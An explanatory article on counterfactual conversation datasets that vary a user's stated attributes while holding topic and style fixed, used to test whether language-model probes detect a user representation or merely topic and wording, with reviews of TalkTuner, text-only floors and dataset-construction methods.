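# Counterfactual conversation datasets that change the user and hold the topic fixed

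## What does it mean to change the user and keep the topic fixed?

A counterfactual conversation dataset is a collection of conversations with a language model in which researchers change one thing and leave everything else alone. Researchers build such datasets to learn what information a model holds about the person it is talking to. Ordinary conversations are a poor guide to this, because who someone is, what she asks about and how she writes all vary together. The simplest version is a pair. A woman asks a chatbot about a loan, once as a 19-year-old and once as a 70-year-old:

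> "I am 19 years old. Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car?"
>
> "I am 70 years old. Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car?"

These two messages form a *matched pair*, two conversations intended to be identical except for one chosen difference. The model performs the same arithmetic on both, so any difference in the numbers it has computed by the final question mark must come from the age. It is harder to tell whether that difference represents an older person or only reflects the number 70 in the text.

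### Activations, probes and directions

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("unhappiness" may become "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where a mechanism called attention mixes information from earlier text into each of them. The vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. *Activations* are the numbers the model computes at each layer for each token. Because of attention, an age stated at the start of a message can change the activations at the end.

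One activation can hold thousands of numbers, too many for anyone to read by eye. Researchers therefore train a *probe*, which Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes as a classifier that learns to predict some property from a model's representations. To build an age probe, a researcher collects activations from many conversations, labels each with the user's age group, fits the probe on some of them and tests it on the rest. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each number in the activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

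> p(older) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

The weights are a vector of the same length as the activation, so they point somewhere in the space of possible activations. A *direction* is a vector along which a property such as the user's age appears to vary. We can also get a direction without training anything, by averaging the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts and subtracting one average from the other. Noël (2026) describes this method in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* for a different property, a model's recognition that someone is testing it.

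These datasets are meant to help find the *user representation*, the information about the user's attributes that a model holds in its activations and may use in its answers. A *user attribute* is a property of the person, such as age, gender, race, education or expertise. The representation can be wrong about the attribute. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, stress that what matters is who the model takes the user to be, for which no outside record exists. They ask the model multiple-choice questions about the user and record the probability it gives each answer. The literature often calls this a "belief", a shorthand that need not imply anything like a human opinion. A probe can be trained on users' real ages or on the model's own guesses, and these targets differ whenever the model guesses badly.

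### When an age probe detects pensions

Suppose a researcher gathers 100 conversations, 50 from people over 65 and 50 from people under 25. Forty of the older users and five of the younger ones ask about pensions. A probe that detects only pension talk, and labels users old if they mention pensions and young otherwise, would be right about 40 of the older users and 45 of the younger ones. Its 85% accuracy would make it look like a respectable age probe. Collecting another 10,000 conversations from the same source would not reveal the problem, because age and pension talk are correlated in those too.

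Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026), in *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, describe this problem as the topic acting as a proxy for the group. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already noted the risk in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, which presents a dashboard that shows users what a chatbot has inferred about them. Their example was too many male users in conversations about luxury vehicles. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with a probe for grammatical category, which may succeed by recognising individual words, because many words occur almost exclusively as nouns or as verbs.

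Authorship researchers met the same difficulty earlier, and *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022) is named after it. A program that learns to judge whether one person wrote two texts can do well by detecting that both are about football. The remedy, as summarised in *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), uses sets of three texts. Two come from one author in different conversations, and the third comes from another author in one of those conversations. A program that relies on topic will pair the wrong texts. Conversations that hold the topic fixed apply this reasoning to users, but while authorship researchers want to keep style, someone looking for a representation of age must also avoid mistaking style for age.

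### Changing one thing at a time

The notation h(u, t, s) denotes the activation at a chosen layer and token when the text signals user attribute *u*, deals with topic *t* and has style *s*. Topic is what the conversation is about, and style covers dialect, formality, vocabulary and length. This notation is somewhat idealised, because the model receives only a text, and *u*, *t* and *s* are labels that people attach to it.

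Now compare a 70-year-old who asks formally about a pension with a 19-year-old who asks casually about a car loan. The difference between their activations splits into three parts:

> h(70, pension, formal) − h(19, loan, casual) =
>
> [h(70, pension, formal) − h(19, pension, formal)]  (change of user)
>
> + [h(19, pension, formal) − h(19, loan, formal)]  (change of topic)
>
> + [h(19, loan, formal) − h(19, loan, casual)]  (change of style)

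The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation holds whatever the model does internally. A direction that comes from subtracting the average younger user from the average older user in a natural dataset contains all three kinds of change, in unknown proportions. The comparison a researcher wants changes *u* alone:

> h(u₁, t, s) − h(u₀, t, s)

In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) compute such a difference by taking the activation after a conversation that contains hints of the user's identity and subtracting the activation after a neutral conversation. Both conversations follow the same scaffold of topics and end with the same request for film recommendations. They read the activation at the last token of that request, where it already integrates every earlier turn.

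A single pair shows the effect of age for one topic in one style. Changing the user's age from 19 to 70 might shift the activation differently when the question is about gardening. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) formally defines counterfactual pairs as differing in only one underlying concept, and it counts a concept as linearly encoded if the difference within every such pair points along the same vector. Age would therefore need to have the same direction for loans, pensions and gardening, which a researcher can't check with pairs on only one topic.

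### How the user gets into the text

The model never meets the user, so *u* can enter only through a *cue*, which is anything in the text that signals a user attribute. Some cues state the attribute and others leave it to inference:

> "I am 70 years old."
>
> "My grandchildren gave me this phone when I retired."

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) uses four kinds of demographic cue: first names, dialect, earlier conversations and stated labels. A name cue is a line of stored memory, placed before the question, that gives the user's name, such as Tyrone.

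A cue about who the user is can also change the conversation's topic or style. Yan and Le's hints include food, hobbies and cultural references, so a user who mentions a Kwanzaa celebration also brings a holiday into the conversation. Yan and Le limit this by fixing the topic of the chatbot's replies and the wording of the last question, but they cannot remove it, because the cue is itself subject matter. Dialect causes the same problem with style. When Tonneau and colleagues turn "I have had" into "I done had" to signal that a user is Black, they change both the user *u* and the style *s*.

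A stated age is easier to control, particularly with a *template*: a fixed sentence or dialogue with a slot for different cues or subjects.

> "I am {age} years old. Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy {item}?"
>
> "I am 70 years old. Should I take a fixed-rate loan to buy a used car?"

Templates fix every word outside their slots, so researchers can compare a model's behaviour on the same prompt across users, as Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*. But someone still has to choose the template's wording. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) treats a single template as only one way of expressing a group identity and uses four for each group, including a first-person statement and a structured profile.

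A user description can be paired with a different description or with none. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) pairs a prompt that contains a demographic description with the same text without one. A difference within that pair mixes the effect of the particular identity with the effect of having any personal description. Comparing a 19-year-old user with a 70-year-old user removes the second effect, since both state an age, but it cannot show which age moved the activation from its value when no age is given.

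Age may also affect the right answer. A careful adviser might well discuss repayment periods differently with a 70-year-old. This matters when someone wants to call a difference in the advice a bias, so Tonneau and colleagues use only questions whose proper answer does not depend on the user's race or gender. A comparison of activations is still valid, because it only measures what changed inside the model.

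### Crossing users with topics

A *crossed design* is a dataset in which every user attribute appears with every topic, so that neither predicts the other. With two ages and two topics it has four cells:

Two conversations begin with "I am 19 years old". One continues with the car loan question and the other with a pension question. Two more conversations begin with "I am 70 years old" and continue with the same two questions, one in each.

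If each cell holds 25 of the 100 conversations, the pension detector's accuracy drops from 85% to 50%, which is chance. Researchers can also use the grid to compare the age groups within each topic and calculate how much the user's effect depends on the topic.

Weeber and colleagues cross each of 1,666 questions with six kinds of cue and ten users. They give each user only one marked attribute because running every combination of age, gender and race would have cost too much. *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) combines 14 user conditions, six assistant conditions and 100 scenarios, which makes 8,400 configurations for each combination of models.

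Balance between users and topics does not protect against *leakage*, an unintended difference in the text that varies with the label and lets a probe predict it. Here the topic is the same and the ages are as planned:

> "I am 19 years old. Should I get a fixed-rate loan for a used car?"
>
> "I am 70 years old. I would be most grateful for your advice on whether a fixed-rate loan might suit the purchase of a used car."

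If the dataset's writer makes every older user this courteous, a probe can sort the conversations by length or politeness without using age. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, warns more generally that a high probe score may reflect only information already evident from the input. The warning applies even to the clean pair about the car loan, where a probe that separates the two messages perfectly may have learned to recognise the numerals 19 and 70.

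### The mirror design

The mirror design fixes the user and the style and changes only the subject matter, so that it measures h(u, t₁, s) − h(u, t₀, s):

> "I am 19 years old. How does a car loan work?"
>
> "I am 19 years old. How does a pension work?"

An age probe should return the same result for both questions. If it moves towards "older" on the pension question, the probe may be responding to pension vocabulary rather than to the model's representation of the user. Or the representation itself may have moved, because most people who asked about pensions in the model's training text were old. The probe's output looks the same either way, so distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as the model's answers.

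Stating the user's age matters in this design because, without it, a shift towards "older" could be a reasonable guess from the topic. Once she has said that she is 19, the topic gives no further information about her age.

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, build conversations in which either the user or the topic can be changed. A simulated user opens with a stated identity or a plain greeting, then asks six template questions about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. The items that fill the templates are either neutral or stereotypically associated with some group. Adding a stated identity while the items stay neutral changes the user, while keeping the stated identity and replacing neutral items with ones stereotypically associated with a different group changes the topic. They argue that a model should retain what users have said about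 themselves, regardless of the topics that follow.

### What goes wrong if the probe reads topic

A 24-year-old might ask a chatbot about her grandmother's pension and see a display reporting that the chatbot has classified her as an older adult. The probe behind the display detects the topic of the conversation, and it has responded to the word "pension". She has no way of knowing this and may wrongly conclude that the chatbot has misclassified her.

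The problem is worse when the 24-year-old tries to correct the display. Suppose she sets it to "young adult", and the software shifts the model's activations along the supposed age direction. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández use a similar edit to pull a model back towards the identity a user has stated. If the direction consists largely of pension content, the edit weakens that content and leaves the user representation mostly unchanged. *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with numerical facts about people and places, describes the general hazard: a probe aimed at one attribute can also pick up others, and interventions that rely on it then have side effects. The 24-year-old might get a vaguer explanation of her grandmother's pension that still addresses her as a retiree. Because her answer would have changed,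 an evaluation that counted changed answers would record the correction as a success.

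## What does a probe learn when topic and wording are left free?

Chen and colleagues trained the probes behind their dashboard, TalkTuner, on conversations written by language models. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's open-weight Llama-2-Chat played users with an assigned attribute, such as being an older adult, under a prompt that asked for creative topics. This produced 13,900 conversations across four user attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Each conversation was labelled with the attribute assigned in the prompt.

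Both models are now several generations old, but researchers still reuse the conversations and the design of the probes. The role-play prompt fixed the user's attribute and left the topic, vocabulary and tone to the generating model. That model may write about dinosaurs in short sentences when playing a child, and about retirement in a courteous tone when playing an older adult.

Chen and colleagues knew that this could go wrong, so they had GPT-4, a stronger OpenAI model, check the conversations for consistency with the assigned attribute, range of topics and hidden correlations. These checks catch careless data, but they do not hold the topic fixed. Suppose the children in a dataset talk about 50 topics and the older adults about 50 different ones. The dataset then covers a wide range of topics, but a classifier can label every user correctly by learning which topics belong to which group.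 The consistency check may even make the problem worse, because GPT-4 can confirm that a user seems to be an older adult only if something in the text reveals it, and a much simpler classifier may be able to learn the same clue.

### The two probes

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of linear probes on the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. For a *reading probe*, they added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" to the end of the conversation and took the activation at its last token. For a *control probe*, they took the activation at the end of the user's message, with nothing added. They used the control probes to shift the model's activations and so change its answers.

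The reading probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, and the control probes 91% to 96%. The dataset has four age groups (child, adolescent, adult and older adult), so always guessing the most common one would be right about 25% of the time. Against that baseline, 98% looks like strong evidence that the model represents its user's age.

The two numbers measure slightly different things. The added sentence leads up to the user's age, so a reading probe measures what the model computes when its next word should be an age. A control probe is closer to ordinary use, where nobody has mentioned the subject, and it did worse on all four attributes.

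### A classifier that never sees the model

In October 2026, Garg asked how well a classifier could do on the same conversations without any language model. The *text-only floor* is the accuracy a classifier reaches from surface features of the text alone. The pension detector in the earlier example is one such classifier that uses a single word.

Garg used *n*-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or characters. The features were single words such as "homework", pairs of words such as "my grandchildren", and strings of two to four characters, which also capture spelling, punctuation and word endings. Garg gave less weight to features that appear in most conversations. Garg tried both linear and nonlinear classifiers, and the linear one performed better every time.

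Each attribute had between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations. Garg held out a fifth of them for testing and compared the results with the accuracies that Chen and colleagues had published:

| Attribute | Most common group | Floor, whole conversation (95% interval) | Floor, user's turns only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
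| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Counting words and characters works about as well as reading the activations of a 13-billion-parameter model. All four reading probes score within the 95% interval of the floor set by those counts, with gender at the top edge and education at the bottom. All four control probes score below the floor's central estimate, and the age and education control probes score below the whole interval.

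In the column for the user's turns, the classifier sees only what the user wrote, and the floor hardly changes. The role-played users' own words are therefore enough for it to classify them. It doesn't need clues from the chatbot's replies, such as simpler explanations for a user the chatbot has guessed is a child.

### The share of the headroom

A probe score of 0.94 is impressive if the floor is 0.50 and unremarkable if the floor is 0.92. To put scores from different datasets on one scale, Garg adds a *ceiling*, the best score that anyone could reach from the full input, and calls the gap between floor and ceiling the *headroom*. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

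> share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A share of 0 means the probe does no better than the text classifier, and a negative share means it does worse. A share of 1 means the probe extracts everything that can be inferred from the input.

The ceiling is hard to know. Some conversations may contain no hint of the user's gender, in which case nobody could label them all correctly, but we cannot easily count them. Garg therefore sets the ceiling to 1, its highest possible value. For the gender reading probe the formula gives

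> (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25

Garg reports 0.27, presumably because the published calculation uses unrounded scores. Either way, the probe appears to recover about a quarter of what the surface text does not account for, which seems like a modest but real finding.

That figure changes a lot with small changes in the floor or the ceiling. The floor's interval is 0.89 to 0.94, and the share is 0.05 / 0.11, or 0.45, at the lower end and 0 at the upper end. If 4% of the conversations gave no usable clue and every classifier got them wrong, the ceiling would be 0.96 and the share would double to 0.5. The two-point difference between probe and floor is only about 12 to 18 conversations in a test set the size of Garg's.

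When the floor is close to 1, the formula for the share divides one small number by another, so a small error in either can change the result a lot. For a fixed probe score *p*, a floor *f* and a ceiling of 1, the share falls at a rate of (1 − p) / (1 − f)² as the floor rises. With *p* = 0.94 and *f* = 0.92, that rate is about 9, so an error of one percentage point in the floor moves the share by roughly nine points. With a floor of 0.50, the same error would move it by only about a quarter of a point. The education control probe scored only four points below the floor, yet its share is −1.17. For user attributes, Garg therefore compares scores directly instead of relying on the share.

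Some probes do well under this method. Garg applied it to an earlier claim that Llama-2 models represent where places are in the world. The spelling of a place name alone sets a floor of 0.61 (proportion of variance explained), and the published probes reach 0.88 for the smaller model and 0.91 for the larger. They recover 70% and 77% of the headroom, which is large enough for those percentages to be meaningful. By contrast, in the TalkTuner conversations even a perfect probe could score only two to eight points above the floor set by the text.

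### One generator's text and another's

If the classifier had learned how people of different ages talk, it should not matter which model wrote the conversations. Garg tested this by training on GPT-3.5's conversations and testing on Llama-2-Chat's, and the floor fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. The released data contain no Llama-2-Chat conversations about education, which leaves three attributes:

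| Attribute | Train and test on GPT-3.5 | Train and test on Llama-2-Chat | Train on GPT-3.5, test on Llama-2-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Garg concludes that part of the cue is the generating model's style rather than the user's attribute. The evidence is stronger for socioeconomic status than for age. When tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations, a classifier of socioeconomic status is 97% accurate if it was trained on that model's conversations and 90% accurate if it was trained on GPT-3.5's, and the 95% intervals do not overlap. So some of what a classifier learns about rich and poor users from GPT-3.5's text does not hold for Llama-2-Chat's. The drop for age is smaller, and the intervals just touch.

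For gender, by contrast, the classifier trained on GPT-3.5's conversations does almost as well on Llama-2-Chat's as one trained on them directly (0.76 against 0.77), so training on a different generator made almost no difference. The fall from 0.95 to 0.76 is therefore little evidence of whether the two generators signal gender in the same way. Llama-2-Chat's male and female users may be harder to tell apart by their wording, or there may have been too few of its conversations to learn from (the interval around 0.77 runs from 0.71 to 0.82).

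"Style" may also be too narrow a term for what failed to transfer. Suppose GPT-3.5 writes wealthy users who ask about yachts, and Llama-2-Chat writes wealthy users who ask about private schools. A classifier trained on the first set will do worse on the second because the topics differ, even if both models write in the same tone.

Much still carries over, since the probe scores 0.88 on a four-way age question where chance is 0.25. Both generators must have used many of the same words for the same kinds of people. Testing on text from another source, a common remedy for leakage, removes the effect of one generator's habits but not of the associations both generators share.

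### Accuracy that rises with depth

Chen and colleagues found that their probes grew more accurate with layer depth, and they used this to answer the suspicion that the probes pick up only the wording of the text. They reasoned that a probe that needed only the words should already do well in the early layers, which are closest to the text. They therefore took the rise in accuracy as a sign that the model was computing something more in the later layers.

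The argument doesn't account for where the probe reads. A reading probe uses the vector at the last token of "I think the age of this user is", and that token is the same in every conversation. Before any attention, the vector contains nothing about the rest of the text, so the probe's accuracy is at chance. Each layer of attention then adds information from the earlier text. Accuracy would therefore climb even if the model did nothing except carry "homework" and "retirement" forward to the last token. The *n*-gram classifier, by contrast, receives the whole conversation at once. A fairer test would compare the late layers with a classifier that receives the initial vectors of all the tokens, so that both have access to the whole text.

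Later work on a smaller and newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, also gives the depth argument little support. *It's How You Ask* (2026) used 2,068 texts with a name at the end and trained probes at every layer to detect whether the writing style was one associated with women or with men, and whether the name was a woman's or a man's. The style probe reached 98.8% and the name probe 71.7%, and both peaked at layer 5 of 28. Since the name is a cue to who the writer is, depth did not separate the person from the manner of writing in this experiment. An early peak for style alone might have supported Chen and colleagues, because it would have suggested that a probe that keeps improving after layer 5 is using something besides style.

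An informal forum post, *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?*, comes closer to the original case, because its author trained new age probes for Llama-3.2-3B on 600 of the TalkTuner conversations. Accuracy again rose towards the middle layers and then stayed high. The author then gave the probes short messages with an obvious topic:

> "I like dinosaurs and eating candy"
>
> "Suggest fun things to do during retirement"

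The first consistently triggered the probe for children. The second triggered the probe for older adults in the later layers. So even a signal that appears only in the later layers can come from the topic. The author reports that the age-related nouns caused these responses, but gives no figures.

This evidence is thin, with only two example messages and no text-only floor. It also doesn't show that the probes were wrong, since a message about dinosaurs and candy reasonably suggests a child wrote it when nothing else is known. Another result in the same post makes it harder to treat the probe's output as the model's view of its user. When the author asked the model directly which of the four age groups each user belonged to, it overwhelmingly answered "child", whatever the label. The model may represent age accurately without reporting it, or the probe may have worked out the right answer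 from topic words that the model itself had never combined into an age.

### What the floor leaves undecided

Garg states that the published accuracies can neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its user. A model could compute an excellent estimate of its user's age even if a word counter does just as well on the same conversations.

Any such comparison can also reveal only so much. The model computes its activations from the text, so they cannot contain more information about the user than the text does. A floor measures how much a simple classifier can learn from the surface of a few thousand labelled conversations. A language model was trained on far more text and may connect a rare word with old age even if the word occurs only once in the dataset. This knowledge would raise a probe above the floor only if the common words failed to identify some users, and in these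 conversations they identify nearly all of them.

A probe that scores below the floor also doesn't prove that the activations lack information about the user beyond the wording. By the end of the user's message, the activations may no longer encode much of the exact wording, which the *n*-gram classifier keeps in full. The control probes would then score lower because of the missing wording, even if the activations had gained other information about the user. A classifier trained on the *n*-grams and activations together could test this by showing whether it beats one trained on the *n*-grams alone. Garg ran this test on other models, including one trained to play the board game Othello. For the Othello model, adding the activations improved accuracy by 18 points with one way of labelling the discs and gave no improvement with another.

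The floor also doesn't show what leaked. The features mix stated attributes ("I am 72"), topic words ("pension") and style ("I should be most grateful"), and the classifier returns one accuracy for all of them. A score of 0.98 could come almost entirely from topic, almost entirely from style, or from both, with either one enough on its own. If the leak comes from topic, the dataset's writers need to give every group the same subjects, but that will not help if it comes from style.

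Garg suggests that a proper test would need conversations whose wording does not signal the attribute. Taken literally, this is impossible, because an attribute can reach the model only through a cue in the text. But researchers can choose the cue, state it plainly and keep it separate from the rest of the conversation, which Chen and colleagues' role-play prompt did not do.

### Whose stereotypes?

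Neplenbroek and colleagues raised a related objection in *Reading Between the Prompts*, more than a year before the floors were calculated. They point out that the TalkTuner users seldom state their attributes, which appear mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote the conversations. When prompted to write as a woman, the model produces what it associates with women.

Training a probe on stereotyped conversations inflates its score and also makes its labels hard to interpret. If a dashboard labels a man female because he asks for help with clothing design, the chatbot may have assumed that he is a woman, or the probe may only have learned from GPT-3.5's role-play that women talk about clothes. The probe's output cannot distinguish these cases, because the stereotype is part of what the probe was trained to label "female". The problem is worse for the conversations that Llama-2-Chat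 wrote, because the same family of models produced both the associations in the text and the activations that were supposed to reveal them.

Their own probes learn from the opening message alone, in which the user either states an attribute or gives a plain greeting. The training set contains between 442 and 1,282 of these messages per attribute, and the probe has a "no information" option for the greetings. Without that option, a gender probe would have to choose male or female even when the model has no estimate of the user's gender.

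These probes reach 100% accuracy within the first half of the layers in all three models tested. That is no more impressive than Chen and colleagues' 98%, because a word counter could surely also learn to spot "I am a 16-year-old". The advantage is that we know which words the probe learned from. None of them concern clothes, beer or shopping centres, so if the probe's output changes when the user later brings up clothing design, it did not learn that from its training labels.

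### Conversations that people wrote

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek and colleagues repeated the exercise on chatbot conversations with real users, who reported their own attributes but did not write in order to display them. They used 8,011 conversations from PRISM, with 1,500 participants in 75 countries, and 26,521 from the Community Alignment Dataset, with 1,220 participants in India and the United States. They trained probes on Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B and scored them by macro F1. This metric gives each group a score that penalizes both wrong inclusions and missed members, then averages the scores across groups, so a probe cannot do well by always predicting the largest group.

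The best probes scored about 40 out of 100 when choosing among all the groups, and about 70 on balanced data with two groups. These scores usually beat guessing but were far below those on role-played conversations. Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, did not do well either when asked directly. It beat always naming the most common group on only two of seven attributes, gender and English proficiency. On age it scored 50.5, compared with 52.8 for always naming the most common group.

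We cannot subtract one set of results from the other, because the models, attributes and measures all differ. The low scores on Community Alignment also don't show that the models lack a representation of the user. In most of those conversations, the participant began from a ready-made opening prompt, such as a coffee lover's request for cafes in Pondicherry, which reveals almost nothing about age or education, so even the best possible probe might score low. In the TalkTuner data, a probe can already score high from topic and wording alone. Both datasets therefore leave little room for a user representation to raise the score.

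The newer study compared its probes with random guessing and with always guessing the most common group. A probe may beat both by detecting the topic, especially in PRISM, where many participants chose what to talk about. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that the topic of the earlier conversation predicted the models' advice on matters such as salary and medical care better than any information the researchers had about the user. For example, the salary that Qwen3.6 27B recommended depended mainly on whether the user had been talking about a job search or about travel.

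## How are conversations written so that only the user differs?

Researchers who want the user and the topic to vary independently must write the conversations themselves or find real ones that happen to match. Writing them used to be difficult. In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) studied which concepts in a text, such as its topic or a person's gender, cause a classifier's decision. Comparing each text with a copy that lacked only one concept would haveLED to a direct test, but paying people to edit thousands of texts cost too much, and the language models of the time could not convincingly change one concept while leaving the rest of the text alone. A program could delete adjectives ("It's a lovely table" became "It's a table"), but it could not delete a topic and leave grammatical sentences. Feder and colleagues therefore changed the representation instead of the text. They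 trained a copy of BERT, an early language model, to drop a chosen concept from its activations while keeping related ones, and then compared a classifier's predictions using the original BERT and the altered copy.

Current models rewrite text easily, but it is still hard to check that the new version changes only the user. Five methods for checking this are in use, with varying success.

### A slot in a template, or a line in front

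In a template, only the slot's content varies, but changing it can also unintentionally change the message's grammar or length. "A 19-year-old" and "an 80-year-old" need different articles, and "a retired schoolteacher" takes up more tokens than "a nurse". Templates are also stilted and repetitive. Few people give their age in a full sentence before asking about a car loan, and a dataset of 1,000 such messages repeats the same sentence 1,000 times.

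The second method leaves the request unchanged and puts a line before it. This line can be a self-introduction or a note of the kind that some chatbots store about their users between conversations. Tonneau and colleagues took 200 names from each of three published lists, choosing the 50 most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender. Putting each name before 4,440 healthcare questions produced 888,000 prompts for each list. They also wrote 23 notes that state the user's race, gender or nationality outright.

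Since the request does not change, it can be a real user's message, which makes this method more realistic than a full template. The note is odd, though, because a chatbot's memory would rarely contain only a user's race.

Names also signal more than race and gender. Choosing the names most strongly associated with a group favours unusual ones. One list of White men's names includes Avrohom, Binyomin and Yitzchok, and another has Athanasios, Gunther and Shlomo, while the third has Adam, Alan and Andy. Some of these suggest a religion or a family's country of origin, and Tonneau and colleagues point out that names signal social class too. Averaging over 50 names reduces the influence of any single name, but not of associations that most names in the group share.

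### The same message in another voice

The third method rewrites the request itself, so that the user's manner of writing provides the cue. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, have a model translate requests into African American Vernacular English. The facts and the question stay the same, but vocabulary, grammar, spelling and formality may change. This kind of cue is realistic because people reveal who they are through how they write more often than by stating it. However, the model's version may differ from how members of the group write.

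Rewriting can also remove cues. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) strips the signs of a user's identity and status from a conversation and keeps every fact that matters to the task. A grader then scores how much a fresh reply to the stripped version differs in substance from the original reply. The grader is told not to speculate about the cause, because one pair of replies may differ by chance and only a pattern across many pairs would be evidence that identity had an effect.

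Removing details about the user's identity keeps most of the original conversation, but someone has to decide which facts are needed for the task, and a borrower's age may be one of them. The remaining text may also still reveal the identity. Feder and colleagues suspected that a classifier could still tell which politician an article was about after they had deleted the name. Similarly, a user who no longer says she is 70 may still mention her bus pass and grandchildren.

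### Role-play on an assigned topic

The fourth method, used in *Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026), assigns the topic as well as the user, whereas Chen and colleagues let their role-players choose the topic. The paper turns user profiles from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, into 1,000 dialogues about career advice and 1,000 about investment advice. GPT-5 plays the user and the much smaller GPT-4.1-nano answers. Other components flag out-of-context messages, rewrite them and review the result. The tested model then answers survey questions after reading the dialogue, after reading the profile as a plain list, or with no information about the user.

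The dialogues have the same assigned topic, but their content can differ. A 25-year-old asking for investment advice may discuss a phone app and her student debt, while a 68-year-old discusses bonds and what to leave his children. A classifier that counts words could easily tell the two dialogues apart. The role-player can also vary everything else about the messages. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) describes users by register, emotional tone, verbosity, formatting, politeness, how they frame a request and how much context they give. Assigning the topic controls none of these, and any of them could vary with the user's age.

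Role-play produces the most natural-looking model-written conversations. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* used language models with invented profiles to write over 7,800 comments in a simulation of Reddit, and people could barely tell these from real ones. But text that fools people can still differ from real text in ways that affect what a model learns. Stanford's *Is Synthetic Data Good Enough to Train User Simulators?* compared two models trained in the same way to imitate users, one on 10,000 synthetic replies and the other on about 10,000 real ones. Training clearly improved the results on synthetic data but made no meaningful difference on real data. This suggests that synthetic users are more predictable than real ones, in which case a probe may learn patterns that no real user would show.

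*Alignment by Stereotyping* also notes a possible confound in using GPT-5 to play the users, since one of the tested models is the closely related GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 may respond strongly to the cues GPT-5 writes because it would have written similar ones.

Studies also often don't make clear whom their simulated users should resemble. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 that used invented personas, and found that many did not properly specify the task or the population of interest. Without that information, we can't judge whether a role-played middle-class 45-year-old is realistic.

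### Real users with the same opening prompt

The fifth method uses real people's conversations that start with the same prompt. About three quarters of the English conversations in the Community Alignment Dataset (19,981) began with one of 560 ready-made prompts, an average of about 36 per prompt, according to *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* by Neplenbroek and colleagues. After each message, the participant saw four replies from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and picked a favourite.

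Tonneau and colleagues grouped conversations with American participants into sets of four, one each from a Black man, a Black woman, a White man and a White woman. The four conversations in each set started from the same prompt and had the same number of turns. They then placed each conversation before a new question, so the entire conversation served as the cue.

The first message is the same word for word, so the activations at its end are also the same, and a probe can't learn anything about the user from them. The user first affects the text by choosing a reply, and then by writing a follow-up. In one conversation, a participant who opens by saying they want to learn an instrument then asks what would suit a middle-aged beginner, which hints at their age. In another, about managing email, the participant mentions using Gmail with Google's Gemini, which introduces a new subject. The topics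 may therefore already match less closely by the second message.

These are real people, but they are asking questions that somebody else wrote, and Neplenbroek and colleagues caution that the participants came from data-labelling platforms. When people choose their own questions, the topics are no longer matched. Participants in PRISM wrote their own opening messages, so Tonneau and colleagues could match conversations only on structure, such as the number of turns.

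### Lining up the tokens

To compare two conversations, a researcher has to decide which activations to subtract. A line in front makes this easy. Call the two opening lines *p* and *q* and let the request *x* have *n* tokens. The request's tokens are the same in both versions, so we can subtract at every one of them:

> dᵢ = hᵢ(p, x) − hᵢ(q, x), for i = 1, …, n

When token *i* is "loan", dᵢ is the activation for "loan" after one opening line minus its activation after the other. The word is the same in both cases, so any difference must have come from the opening line through attention. The cue has to come first because the models discussed here process text from left to right. If the age followed the request, every dᵢ would be zero.

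If one opening line is longer than the other, the researcher has to count tokens from the end of the text to match them across the two versions. The request still sits at a different position in each version, and models also encode position, so a small part of the difference between versions comes from position rather than from the user. Choosing opening lines with the same number of tokens avoids this.

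The words of a rewritten request no longer line up with those of the original, even when both are the same length. "I have had" and "I done had" each have three words, but subtracting one version from the other at the second word compares "have" with "done". This problem arises in Tonneau and colleagues' dialect translations even though their median length ratio to the originals is 1.00.

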